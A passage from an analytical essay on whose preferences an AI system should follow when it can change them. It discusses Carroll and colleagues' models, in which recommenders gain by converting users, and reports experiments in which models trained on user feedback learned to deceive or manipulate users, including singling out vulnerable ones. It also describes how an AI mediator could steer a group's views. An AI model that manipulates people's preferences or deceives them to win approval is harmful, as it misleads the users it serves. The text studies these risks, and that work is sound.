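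Suppose a woman gives three neighbourhoods base scores of 10, 14 and 18, and adds 3 points for whichever one she is used to. Living in the first, she compares 13 with 14 and moves to the second. Once she is used to the second, she compares 17 with 18 and moves to the third, which she will soon score at 21. She moves only if the new neighbourhood's base score is more than 3 points higher than the old one's, so the base score rises with every move and she can't end up back where she started.

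Now suppose she gets bored of wherever she lives and subtracts 3 points from its score. She starts in a neighbourhood that scores 10, and another scores 11. Boredom reduces the first to 7, so she moves to the second. Boredom then reduces the second to 8, and she moves back to the first, which is worth 10 to her again. Each move feels like an improvement when she makes it. Von Weizsäcker calls tastes like these anti-adaptive. They resemble case two of the town, where the majority keeps reversing itself.

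The tendency to value what we already have is the usual reason for distrusting adaptive preferences, but it also prevents a planner who follows people's current preferences from taking them through a series of changes that ends where it began. This supports following current preferences, though there are several gaps between the theorems and an AI system that aggregates preferences.

The theorems rank baskets by whether a person can get from one to the other through a series of improvements. The 2005 model lets consumption change by small amounts, so such a series usually exists. The town has only A and B, and the majority will stay with whichever it has, so neither policy is an improvement on the other. Von Weizsäcker doubts that anyone can directly compare two states when people prefer whichever one they are used to. In the 2013 paper, he also accepts that if people's eventual choices depend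 on their starting tastes, they will very likely settle on only the best of the nearby options.

His model also restricts what can change a person's tastes. In the 2005 version, a list of numbers q records the influence of past consumption and changes over time according to

dq/dt = Qx − αq.

Q represents how strongly each good affects later tastes, and α how quickly the effects fade. Von Weizsäcker extends the theory to influences between people, such as imitation. But a chatbot can influence someone's tastes directly, without waiting for her to get used to anything. It could praise B until she moved from A to B, then praise A until she moved back, and both moves would feel like improvements to her. His result is therefore less useful where the system persuades than where habit is the main influence.

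Von Weizsäcker praises "preference entrepreneurs", who launch a product or project that most people would have rejected beforehand but most endorse once they have it. He thinks a society needs them because majorities with adaptive tastes would otherwise vote for stagnation. This should worry anyone designing a system that aggregates preferences. People in a market can at least refuse to buy, but under this standard the system could justify imposing any policy, provided enough people came to like it.

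The evidence that tastes are generally adaptive is broad and rather loose. Von Weizsäcker points to people's tendency to resist change, and cites the success of Western societies over several centuries as "proof" (his quotation marks). But people also get bored, especially with films, music and videos, which are what recommender systems select.

### Which moment counts as current

Even someone convinced that an AI system should follow current preferences still has to say when it should ask people what they want. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions were current when she gave them. The assistant must either obey the second and ignore a wish that was specifically about moments like this one, or obey the first and overrule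 an adult about what she eats.

To compare the options exactly, they adapt the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In that model a system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a score, and the world moves to a new state. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, lets the person who gives the scores change too. It has five parts:

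- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ, the set of ways in which the person might evaluate things. Each member θ stands for her preferences together with her beliefs and emotions.
- A, the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that the world and the person will be in a given condition at the next step, given their present condition and the system's action.
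- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that the person would give to a step if she were evaluating it from θ.

The same step can therefore get different scores, depending on which θ does the scoring. If the system plans over H steps, it has to add up H scores, and someone has to choose whose scores they are. Three obvious choices are:

- Real-time objective: maximise the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so that the person judges each step by the preferences she has at that step.
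- Initial objective: maximise the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so that the preferences she had at the start judge every step.
- Final objective: maximise the sum of R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so that the preferences she has at the end judge every step, including those before she held them.

All three arguably follow what Alice wants. Carroll and colleagues add that the same model could describe a group, with θ standing for the group's combined preferences at a given time.

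### Bob's scores

Bob gives the first conspiracy item −100 and each later one +100, but we also need his scores for steps without influence. Carroll and colleagues give these in an appendix, in an example they describe as mathematically identical. Bob gives each such step +10 before his conversion and −100 after it. If the system stops showing him the material, he goes back to his old preferences.

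Over two steps, the real-time objective now favours leaving Bob alone, by 20 points to 0, but influence still pays from the third step. These are the three-step totals under each objective, if Bob starts out unconverted:

| Objective | Leave him alone | Show conspiracies at every step | Better total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | +30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Conspiracies |
| Initial | +30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
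| Final | +30 | +300 | Conspiracies |

The final objective favours conspiracies even over a single step, because Bob, once converted, gives his own conversion +100. People often judge events better in hindsight. But when a system can change the preferences Bob will judge by, this objective lets it influence him in any way he will later approve of.

One might object that Bob's −100 is too small. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first item a score low enough to outweigh all the pleasure his later self would get. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to ensure the conversion went ahead, the earlier Bob would lower his again, and this would never end. Adding the scores makes sense only if Bob's two selves use the same scale and neither exaggerates to win.

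The appendix gives a more appealing example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but she would once she had some energy. Her case uses the same numbers as Bob's, so the real-time objective favours nudging her from the third step. Some readers will think this is what a trainer is for, though Carroll and colleagues note that it risks being paternalistic. Going strictly by people's initial wishes protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana.

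The problem remains even if people get used to things in the way von Weizsäcker describes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot playing a cooking game in which doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who likes handling onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than someone who likes handling plates. If the person starts out liking only plates, a robot with the real-time objective gains by blocking the plates until she gives in and starts on the onions. She soon enjoys them, so her tastes have adapted to the task the robot chose.

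### Starting preferences and the reluctant poet

Under the initial objective, the system leaves Bob alone, which may suggest that it should record people's preferences at the start and follow those. A system that gets no credit for satisfying new preferences would seem to have no reason to create any.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences, the initial objective rewards the system for keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues add that if he recovered, the best policy under that objective would be to convert him again, ignoring what he now wants. They call this reward lock-in. In their more ordinary example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns what he likes. If developers train the chatbot to get high scores from that version of Charlie over long conversations, it may encourage those patterns even if he was about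 to question them. Asking him again every month may not help, because the chatbot's encouragement may have kept his answers the same.

The poet example has the opposite problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, although he wouldn't enjoy the life. Left to himself, he never starts. His assistant can push him into it, and doing so scores higher under the initial objective because the ambitious Derek rates a life of poetry highly. But becoming a poet changes his preferences as a side effect. He now hates the life and gives every further step −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because it counts only his original preferences and not his current ones.

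The final objective gives an even stranger result for Derek. The best policy encourages him at every step except the last. When the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and longs for it again, so he looks back with his old ambition and approves of all the years he hated while living them. Under the real-time objective, which fails in Bob's case, the best policy does not try to change Derek.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including some that use a baseline without the system. They find that each either allows undesirable influence in some example or is too cautious to be much use. Small invented examples are enough to refute the claim that an objective is always safe.

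### Longer and shorter plans

The real-time objective is probably the closest match to following current preferences as they change, so it matters whether Bob's example is unusual. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases in which nothing is random and the person has two possible ways of evaluating things, old and new. She changes from old to new only if the system takes a particular influencing action in some state that it can reach, and she can never change back.

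Let r_new be the average score per step, over an unlimited future, that some policy can achieve after the change, scored by her new preferences. Let r_old be the highest such average the system can achieve without ever changing her, scored by her old preferences. According to Theorem 1, if r_new exceeds r_old, then for a sufficiently long horizon every policy that is optimal under the real-time objective will influence her.

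This is because she bears the loss from the change once, while the gain keeps accumulating. Bob falls just outside the theorem because he can revert, but his figures follow the same pattern. Compared with leaving him alone, converting him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at every later step, so two later steps are enough to recover the loss. Even if the gain were only 1 point per step, converting him would still score higher on a plan of 112 steps or more.

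The theorem shows that there is an incentive to influence people whenever they would be easier to satisfy with different preferences. The new preferences don't have to be bad, so the theorem also covers a tutor who makes a pupil love mathematics.

Making the system plan only a short way ahead prevents some kinds of influence but not others. A system can't learn a ten-step strategy if its training covers only three steps, but some kinds of influence work immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will favour clickbait, while one that plans further may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also allow the system to discover strategies that make users addicted.

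No planning length is safe in general. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence is best only for plans of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it is best for every odd number of steps and no even number. Nobody expects real users to behave like the second case, but it rules out a general proof that shorter plans are always safer, or that longer ones are.

### What happens when models learn from approval

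Experiments suggest that training can lead language models to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on simulated user feedback. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

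El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience members' comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

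Most of the trained models did better with the simulated audience. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent, but Qwen's barely improved. At least some of what the models learned from simulated people also worked on real ones. El and Zou showed Llama's pitches to human participants, who chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

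Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. These are the percentages of messages that it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
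| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The rates rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were a few percentage points or less. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled from a low starting point. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

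The experiment is better evidence about deception than about changed preferences. Each simulated person read two messages and picked one, and nobody measured whether their rankings of products or policies had changed. A shopper who chooses a camera because the pitch exaggerates its battery life already wanted a good battery. A defender of current preferences can fairly say that the model got the shopper to choose its message without satisfying her preference.

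That defence means developers can't use the choices they collect as a record of current preferences, at least when the system being trained wrote the information people based their choices on. They would have to find out which outcomes people want and then check whether people got them. That is harder than counting votes for a message, and it brings back some of the outside judgement that the appeal to current preferences was supposed to avoid.

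### Giving several selves a vote

Someone who still wants to go by people's actual preferences could refuse to pick a single moment. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, one of the writers that Carroll and colleagues cite on welfare and changing selves, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person value an option by a weighted sum of how her past, present and future selves would value it. With weights that add up to 1:

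V(option) = w_past × u_past + w_present × u_present + w_future × u_future.

This approach gives weight to a person's preferences at different times, so nobody has to decide which self is the real one. Her past self gets some say because she may have made sacrifices for a project, and her future self gets some because she will have to live with the result.

To apply this to Bob, suppose his past and present selves both rate three steps of conspiracies at −300 and being left alone at +30. If the conspiracies converted him, his future self would rate them at +300. If the system left him alone, his future self would be unconverted and would also rate being left alone at +30.

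| Weights (past, present, future) | Conspiracies | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −60 − 90 + 150 = 0 | 30 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | −30 − 90 + 180 = 60 | 30 |

Only the first set of weights protects Bob. Influencing him gets the higher total whenever his future self has a weight above 0.55. Adding the scores also requires Bob's selves to use a common scale, so the worry about exaggerated scores applies here too.

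Giving equal weight to each year of Bob's life might seem fair, but it puts most of the weight on his future selves. If we count one past year, this year and eight years to come, his future selves together get a weight of 0.8, and conspiracies win by 180 to 30. Most young people have a longer future than past, so equal weights would favour converting them early, which produces the largest number of satisfied later selves.

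Pettigrew designed the sum for a person making choices about her own life, such as whether to have children. Her choice affects which future selves will exist, but she is the one who will become them. When an AI system makes the choice for her, it can create future selves whose preferences count in favor of what it did. The converted Bob exists only because the system converted him, and giving his preferences a large weight rewards the system for converting him.

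Giving no weight to selves that the system created would protect Bob. But a tutor who gave a bored pupil a lasting love of mathematics would also get no credit for it, and an energetic Diana's approval could never count in her trainer's favor. Most people would want to give the pupil's new preference more weight than Bob's. Both may be equally enthusiastic, so whoever sets the weights can't rely on their scores and has to judge how each of them was changed.

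## The case for following reflective preferences

Bob might lose his taste for conspiracies if he looked carefully at the evidence, whereas the pupil would probably still love mathematics whatever he learned about his tutor's methods. This difference suggests counting a preference only if the person would keep it after getting good information and thinking carefully. An AI system would have to estimate which preferences meet that test, because nobody has thought everything through.

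### Brandt's and Railton's tests

Richard Brandt gave one well-known version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at the times when they matter. A man who avoids dogs because one bit him when he was four would picture how rarely dogs bite, and his aversion would be rational only if it survived. Brandt wanted only the facts to change the desire, without any influence from prestige, praise, blame or rewards. A chatbot that took users through the facts in a warm, authoritative voice would break this rule.

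Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, and thinks the answer will settle what he should choose. The test corrects the professor's information but doesn't change how his desires respond to it. Two professors could picture the same facts and come to want different things, and Brandt would call both desires rational.

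Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changed the question to what an idealized version of a person A, called A+, "would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual situation (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). A+ is imagined to have unlimited powers of thought and imagination and to know all the facts about A's body, mind, history and surroundings.

Asking what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, avoids a mistake philosophers call the conditional fallacy. Suppose A is lost in a forest. A+, his better-informed self, knows the way out and doesn't need a map, so if A's good were whatever A+ wanted for himself, it wouldn't include a map. But A+ is advising someone who is still lost, so he can want A to have one. Similarly, an adviser who knew that a resident of South was afraid of hospitals might want her to start by asking for a visiting nurse.

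Railton's test corrects ignorance and bad reasoning about means, but the fully informed A+ can still only choose between possible lives for A on the basis of A's own motives, as changed by the information. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the account can achieve all of Railton's goals, which include grounding a person's good in natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions.

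### Yudkowsky's version for an AI system

Brandt and Railton were writing about individuals, whereas Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a version for an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world on behalf of everyone. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

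A system following his proposal would predict what humanity would want under several conditions:

- If we knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- If we thought faster. With another week to think, someone might find a simpler way to get what she is after, and prefer it.
- If we were more the people we wished we were. Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. He is really acting from hatred, and believes that hatred never justifies killing. The Fred he hopes to become would be horrified by the plan, so the system leaves it out.
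- If we had grown up farther together. The prediction includes conversation and argument between people, since nobody develops their values in a padded cell.

The system would act only where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree. It would also ignore any of a person's desires that they wouldn't want it to consider, and it could change how it makes predictions if people would want that.

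Yudkowsky names three ways a prediction can be a poor guide. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone's answer depends on chance events. "Muddle" is self-contradiction. For example, you wouldn't want a banana if you had one, but would complain if you didn't. The twenty residents in case two of the town are muddled because they turn against whichever policy is in force. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. Fred would accept box B as soon as he looked inside, but some wishes of a far wiser Fred might make no sense to him.

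If the system weighs preferences by these measures, a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The system would need more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one, so an incomprehensible future self could more easily stop something than start it. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that these rules would make the programmers' first design too hard to change, so he moved them to a list of things that people might choose later.

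He also wanted the proposal to protect people from the programmers' own moral mistakes. Programmers who wrote down ten moral rules would probably get some of them wrong, and their machine might enforce the mistakes forever. If the system instead looks for what people would predictably come to regret, it can find errors that the programmers share with everyone else of their time. Many people once thought slavery was normal, and some current practice may look as bad in a century as slavery does now.

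Good and bad changes can both look alarming beforehand. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they had held a veto, they might have blocked something we regard as progress. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off, but the judge could make the same mistake.

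*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether the wiser self is similar enough to the original person to speak for him. A hunter-gatherer wants successful hunts and to become chief, while a modern computer scientist wants to know how a simulated grid of cells will behave. If enough learning would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the scientist, it isn't obvious that we could learn how to help the hunter-gatherer from the scientist's wishes. Railton's approach helps a little, because the scientist can recommend better ways to hunt, but he might no longer see much point in becoming chief.

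Agreement among reflective people could also be unjust. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of humanity would remain selfish after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to add a list of protected rights because he expected to get some of them wrong and thought that deciding the result in advance would amount to taking over the world.

### What reflection does to an adapted preference

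Following reflective preferences works well in the fox's case. If he learned that the grapes were sweet, he would lose his reason for not wanting them, so the system discounts his indifference. It would also discount the view of a woman who thinks degrees are worthless because nobody she knows has one, if she would change her mind after meeting graduates. Amy would probably still love tennis after thinking about her parents' motives, so the system would count that preference in full.

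The rule could also help the villages that share 10 units of funding. North asks for 8 units of medical care and South asks for 2. Suppose South's residents would also ask for 8 if they had lived near North's clinic for a year. A system that used these informed requests would give each village 5 units. South's higher request would come from its own residents, or at least from a prediction of what they would say, rather than from a multiplier the designer chose.

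Now suppose South's residents also believe that decent people don't ask for much. Facts about clinics don't contradict this belief, because it is a standard for judging requests. If it led them to halve their requests, they would ask for 4 units even when informed, and the system would give them about 3.3 of the 10. Generations without a clinic may have taught them this modesty. If so, they would be using an adapted standard to decide whether their other preferences were adapted, and they would find nothing wrong.

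A defender can answer that good information includes the history of the standard. The residents might drop it on learning that landlords had encouraged it to keep their grandparents quiet. Or they might know the whole story and still be proud of asking for little. Monks might ask for equally little out of religious conviction, and few people would want an AI system to correct them. If South's residents would still ask for little after learning everything they could, the theory gives no further reason to discount that preference. Anyone who still thinks South should get 5 units is relying on a view about what people need.

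Reflection is best at correcting beliefs that people have adapted to their circumstances. It is less reliable when deprivation has shaped people's ideas about how much they deserve or whose opinion counts, because they will rely on those ideas when they reflect.

### Someone has to run the reflection

Someone has to choose the information people reflect on, which the discussion so far has taken as given, because nobody can take in every fact that might be relevant. Someone also has to decide which question people consider first and when they stop reflecting. If an AI system makes these choices, it influences the reflective preferences it then aggregates, so the original circularity returns.

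Letting people choose the procedure by reflecting on it doesn't fully solve this, because that reflection also needs a procedure. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an invented word, saying it is no use asking "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier". He proposes starting with an adequate method, using it to predict which method people would prefer, and repeating until the answer stops changing. But he accepts that different starting methods may lead to different final ones, each best by its own standards. The programmers choose where to start, and he says their choice could have a huge effect on humanity's future.

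The order of the arguments alone can change the result. Suppose the town's policy A is to build flats on part of a park and policy B is to leave the park alone. Forty residents favour A and forty favour B whatever they hear, and the other twenty start with no view. All twenty will hear the same two talks, one by families who can't afford to live in the town and one about how poor residents raised the money for the park a century ago so that anyone could use it.

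Each talk moves a listener 4 points, up for A or down for B. If she already leans the other way, it moves her only 2, because she interprets it in light of the earlier talk. A listener who already sees housing as urgent hears the history as nostalgia, and one who already sees the park as held in trust hears the families' talk as a reason to build elsewhere.

| Order | After the first talk | After the second talk | Vote of the whole town |
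|---|---|---|---|
| Families first | +4 | +4 − 2 = +2 | 60 to 40 for A |
| History first | −4 | −4 + 2 = −2 | 60 to 40 for B |

Every listener has heard everything, nobody has lied to her, and she can give reasons for her view. Hearing both talks again in the same order won't bring the two groups' views closer. The listeners who favour A would move from +2 to +6 and then to +4, and those who favour B would move just as far the other way. Either group could sincerely say that it had reflected properly.

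These numbers are invented, and real people sometimes notice that an early argument has affected how they judged a later one. On some questions, careful people will also reach the same answer after hearing the arguments in almost any order. Fred, for example, will want box B whether he hears about the diamond on Monday or Tuesday. Order is likely to matter most where people start without settled views, which is also where reflection can help most.

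The system could give ten of the twenty the talks in one order and the other ten the talks in the other order. The town would then split 50 to 50. That wouldn't choose a policy, but it would show that the earlier majorities had depended on the order of the talks. Yudkowsky would treat the result as spread and have the system leave the choice open. This is probably the right response when the town can wait. But if the town is short of housing, waiting has much the same effect as choosing B.

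### Preferences about how our preferences change

People have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues' Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, so she had a view about which of her later wishes should count. A system could use meta-preferences to decide which changes in people's preferences to allow, so its designers would not have to judge every new preference.

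In *Recognising the Importance of Preference Change* (2022), Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and colleagues called for a field of research on how AI systems change what people want. They thought the field should study meta-preferences, including people's preferences about preference change, and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. For example, someone might be happy for an app to make her like vegetables but not to make her like the app maker's brand.

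Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that meta-preferences are values too, so people will disagree about them just as they disagree about the preferences they were supposed to settle. One resident may want a system to challenge her views while her neighbour wants it to leave his alone, and a rule for choosing between them would express another value. In his view, we must either stop at an arbitrary level or keep appealing to higher-level values forever.

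That objection seems right against any claim of neutrality, but it is weaker against using meta-preferences at all, because people may agree more about how a system should treat them than about what it should do for them. The town's residents could disagree bitterly about the park and still nearly all want the system to tell them when it has chosen the order of the talks. But a system can influence meta-preferences too, and people who have spent years with a persuasive assistant may come to prefer being persuaded.

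### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) tried to write limits on preference change into the mathematics of an AI system. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (commitments and sense of self) and abstract values. These layers can conflict, as when someone takes on extra work to support his family and then never sees them.

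In Kanwal and Tran's model, the world, a person's preferences and her beliefs change together. How they change depends on the system's action and on the "interaction structure", meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for answers. Kanwal and Tran treat the interaction structure separately because designers and institutions control it and because it can influence people even if the algorithm behind it is harmless. Simply asking people what they want can also influence them. In classic experiments, people liked a medical treatment more when the description gave the chance of surviving than when it gave the equivalent chance of dying.

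The system's goal is to improve the person's real well-being, which includes both satisfied preferences and more objective aspects of a good life. It can't observe this directly, so it works from an estimate, and five constraints limit what it may do to her along the way:

- Inner coherence: the total conflict between her layers must stay below a set limit.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
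- Bounded influence: her preferences may move only so far, and so fast, from where they would have gone under a reference policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but the word is a little misleading because designers choose the constraints and how to measure them, and a particular user may never have wanted them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that other sets of constraints are possible and that theirs reflect normative choices.

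Reflective endorsement comes closest to the idea behind this whole approach. Write τ for everything that happened over the period, including the system's actions, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the final time T. The constraint is

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl measures how much she would now prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow. The constraint is meant to stop a system from giving people what they want now but will later regret.

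But the system helped to produce θ_T, the preferences Bob ends up with. He judges the result by those preferences, so he has no regrets whether the recommender converts him or leaves him alone. His dissatisfaction is zero in both cases, so the constraint allows both policies however strictly the designer sets the limit.

The result also depends on T, the time of the assessment. The assistant that encouraged Derek, the reluctant poet, would fail the test while he was still writing poems, but would pass if it stopped encouraging him just before the final assessment. Kanwal and Tran recognise this, and suggest that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead. Derek's assistant would then fail, but Bob's recommender would still pass, because Bob stays satisfied for as long as the recommender keeps him converted.

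The other constraints solve part of this problem. If the conspiracies are false, epistemic integrity rules out converting Bob. If the example were about classical music instead, there would be no false belief to object to, and only a limit on influence might stop the system from changing his taste. That limit would apply equally to a tutor who made a pupil love mathematics, unless the designer chose a different reference policy for education. Kanwal and Tran allow designers to do so, and suggest comparing the system with a human tutor in some cases.

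A weakness of inner coherence is that Elster's fox becomes more coherent by deciding that the grapes are sour. A person whose job conflicts with her ideals can also become coherent either by changing her job or by giving up her ideals. The formula adds up the disagreement between layers without specifying which layer should change. Kanwal and Tran would revise the overworked parent's practical goal to fit the deeper commitment, but that preference for the deeper layer comes from their discussion, not from the formula.

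They also accept that limiting a system's influence can preserve preferences that already reflect discrimination, violence or addiction. Their proposal is a sketch, without an experiment or a full set of definitions, and it mostly concerns one person at a time. They expect the problem to be harder with many users, who also influence each other's preferences.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

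Yudkowsky's system would predict people's reflection without taking part in it. He thought it should not reveal its reasoning, because people who could consult their wiser selves might stop working out their own views. That protects people from the system's influence but leaves them unable to check whether the prediction is right. A more practical approach is to help real people deliberate and then aggregate the preferences they express. They can object when the system misrepresents their views, though the help may also change what they think.

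Researchers at Google DeepMind tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a social or political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a draft. The members then criticized the draft, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

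The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. After deliberating, participants often changed their views, which moved closer together. Successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. Tessler and colleagues replicated the findings in an online citizens' assembly whose members were demographically representative of the United Kingdom.

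This is good evidence that a language model can write statements that groups like, though 56 per cent is a modest lead and the human mediators weren't trained professionals. It is weaker evidence that the participants reached reflective preferences. The machine selected drafts by predicted approval, which is closer to aggregating current preferences about wording, and it didn't check facts. When a group converges, its members may have understood each other better, or they may have found the statement an appealing compromise.

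A mediator could also steer a group that approves of every step. Suppose five people place their preferred level of a local tax at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each accepts any statement within 3 points of their own view. At first, only a statement at exactly 5 would satisfy everyone. The mediator instead proposes 6, which four accept, and after discussing it everyone moves halfway towards it. Their views are now 4, 5, 5.5, 6 and 7, and all five would accept a statement at 7.

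If the mediator had started with 4, the same process would have produced unanimous acceptance of 3. The final vote is five out of five both times, so a record of approval wouldn't distinguish the two mediators from each other or from one that had proposed 5. The example assumes that people's views shift a lot after one round, and real groups may be more stubborn. But the mediator needs only some freedom to choose among statements that people find acceptable, and doesn't have to lie or pressure anyone.

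This kind of influence doesn't require argument. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network. Cooperation rose across the network because the agents had changed who worked with whom. An AI facilitator that decides which residents talk to each other may similarly influence what they come to want.

### Several facilitators and a chance to revise

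Defenders of reflection can reply that these problems call for better procedures. A town could use several independent facilitators, each choosing its own information and order of questions, and give more weight to conclusions that people reach with all of them. In the park example, a facilitator who put the families first and another who put the history first would get opposite majorities, so the town would know that neither result deserved much confidence. If residents working with ten very different facilitators all ended up wanting a clinic, it would be hard to attribute the result to any one facilitator's choices.

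The facilitators have to be independent for this to work. Ten chatbots built on the same model, or trained on similar ratings, may all rate the same arguments as sensible and the same compromise as fair. The town would do better to have people with opposed interests help choose the materials, and to publish the drafts that each facilitator rejected. Even fully independent facilitators won't correct a standard that all the residents share, so South's modesty might remain after deliberation with all ten.

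The other common reply is that reflection should stay open to revision. If residents regret leaving the park alone, they can return to the question next year with new arguments. Yudkowsky similarly wanted his system to change its rules if people screamed, or predictably would. This is an advantage over fixing people's initial preferences forever. But flats are hard to remove, and people only ask for a revision if they want one. Bob won't ask, and neither will a town that has grown used to the outcome. Reopening the question on a fixed date, with a new facilitator and the talks in the opposite order, would at least not depend on anyone feeling dissatisfied.

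## The case for following uninfluenced preferences

A town that has grown used to an outcome may keep voting for it. Someone who thinks those votes prove little could ask what the residents would want if the AI system had never influenced them. These preferences needn't be wise or well informed, but the system didn't produce them, so judging it by them avoids rewarding it for satisfying wants it created.

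### Support that the system produced

We usually treat people's approval as evidence that someone has served them well, but it is much weaker evidence if they would have approved however well they were served. A restaurant that could hypnotise its customers into loving the soup would get good reviews for any soup. Similarly, in case one of the town, either policy would end up with 60 per cent support, so that support is much weaker evidence that the chosen policy serves people well.

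Suppose that without the system neither policy would be in force, and that 8 of the twenty movable residents would then favour A and 12 would favour B. The town would split 48 to 52, and a system following uninfluenced preferences would choose B. Write x₀ for the situation without the system. In the notation used earlier, the system adopts

x = F(P(x₀)).

The preferences on the right no longer depend on x, so the chosen policy can't help create the preferences that justify it. The system gains nothing by persuading the twenty to support B, because it doesn't count their later support. They may still come to love B once they have it, but their enthusiasm isn't evidence that B was the right choice.

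Carroll and colleagues' do-nothing policy makes "without the system" precise. Under that policy, a person's way of evaluating things passes through some sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on as she ages, reads and argues with her friends. Carroll and colleagues call the probabilities of the possible sequences her natural reward evolution. A policy π influences her if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | do nothing).

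This definition has a small loophole because it compares probabilities, not particular lives. If a listener left alone would be equally likely to take up jazz or folk, a system could toss a coin to choose one and steer her toward it. Her probabilities would be the same as before, so she would count as uninfluenced under the definition, even though the system picked her taste.

### Scoring by the preferences people would have had

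The gentlest way to use this baseline is to let the system act as it likes but score its actions by the person's natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts objective. The system maximises the expected value of

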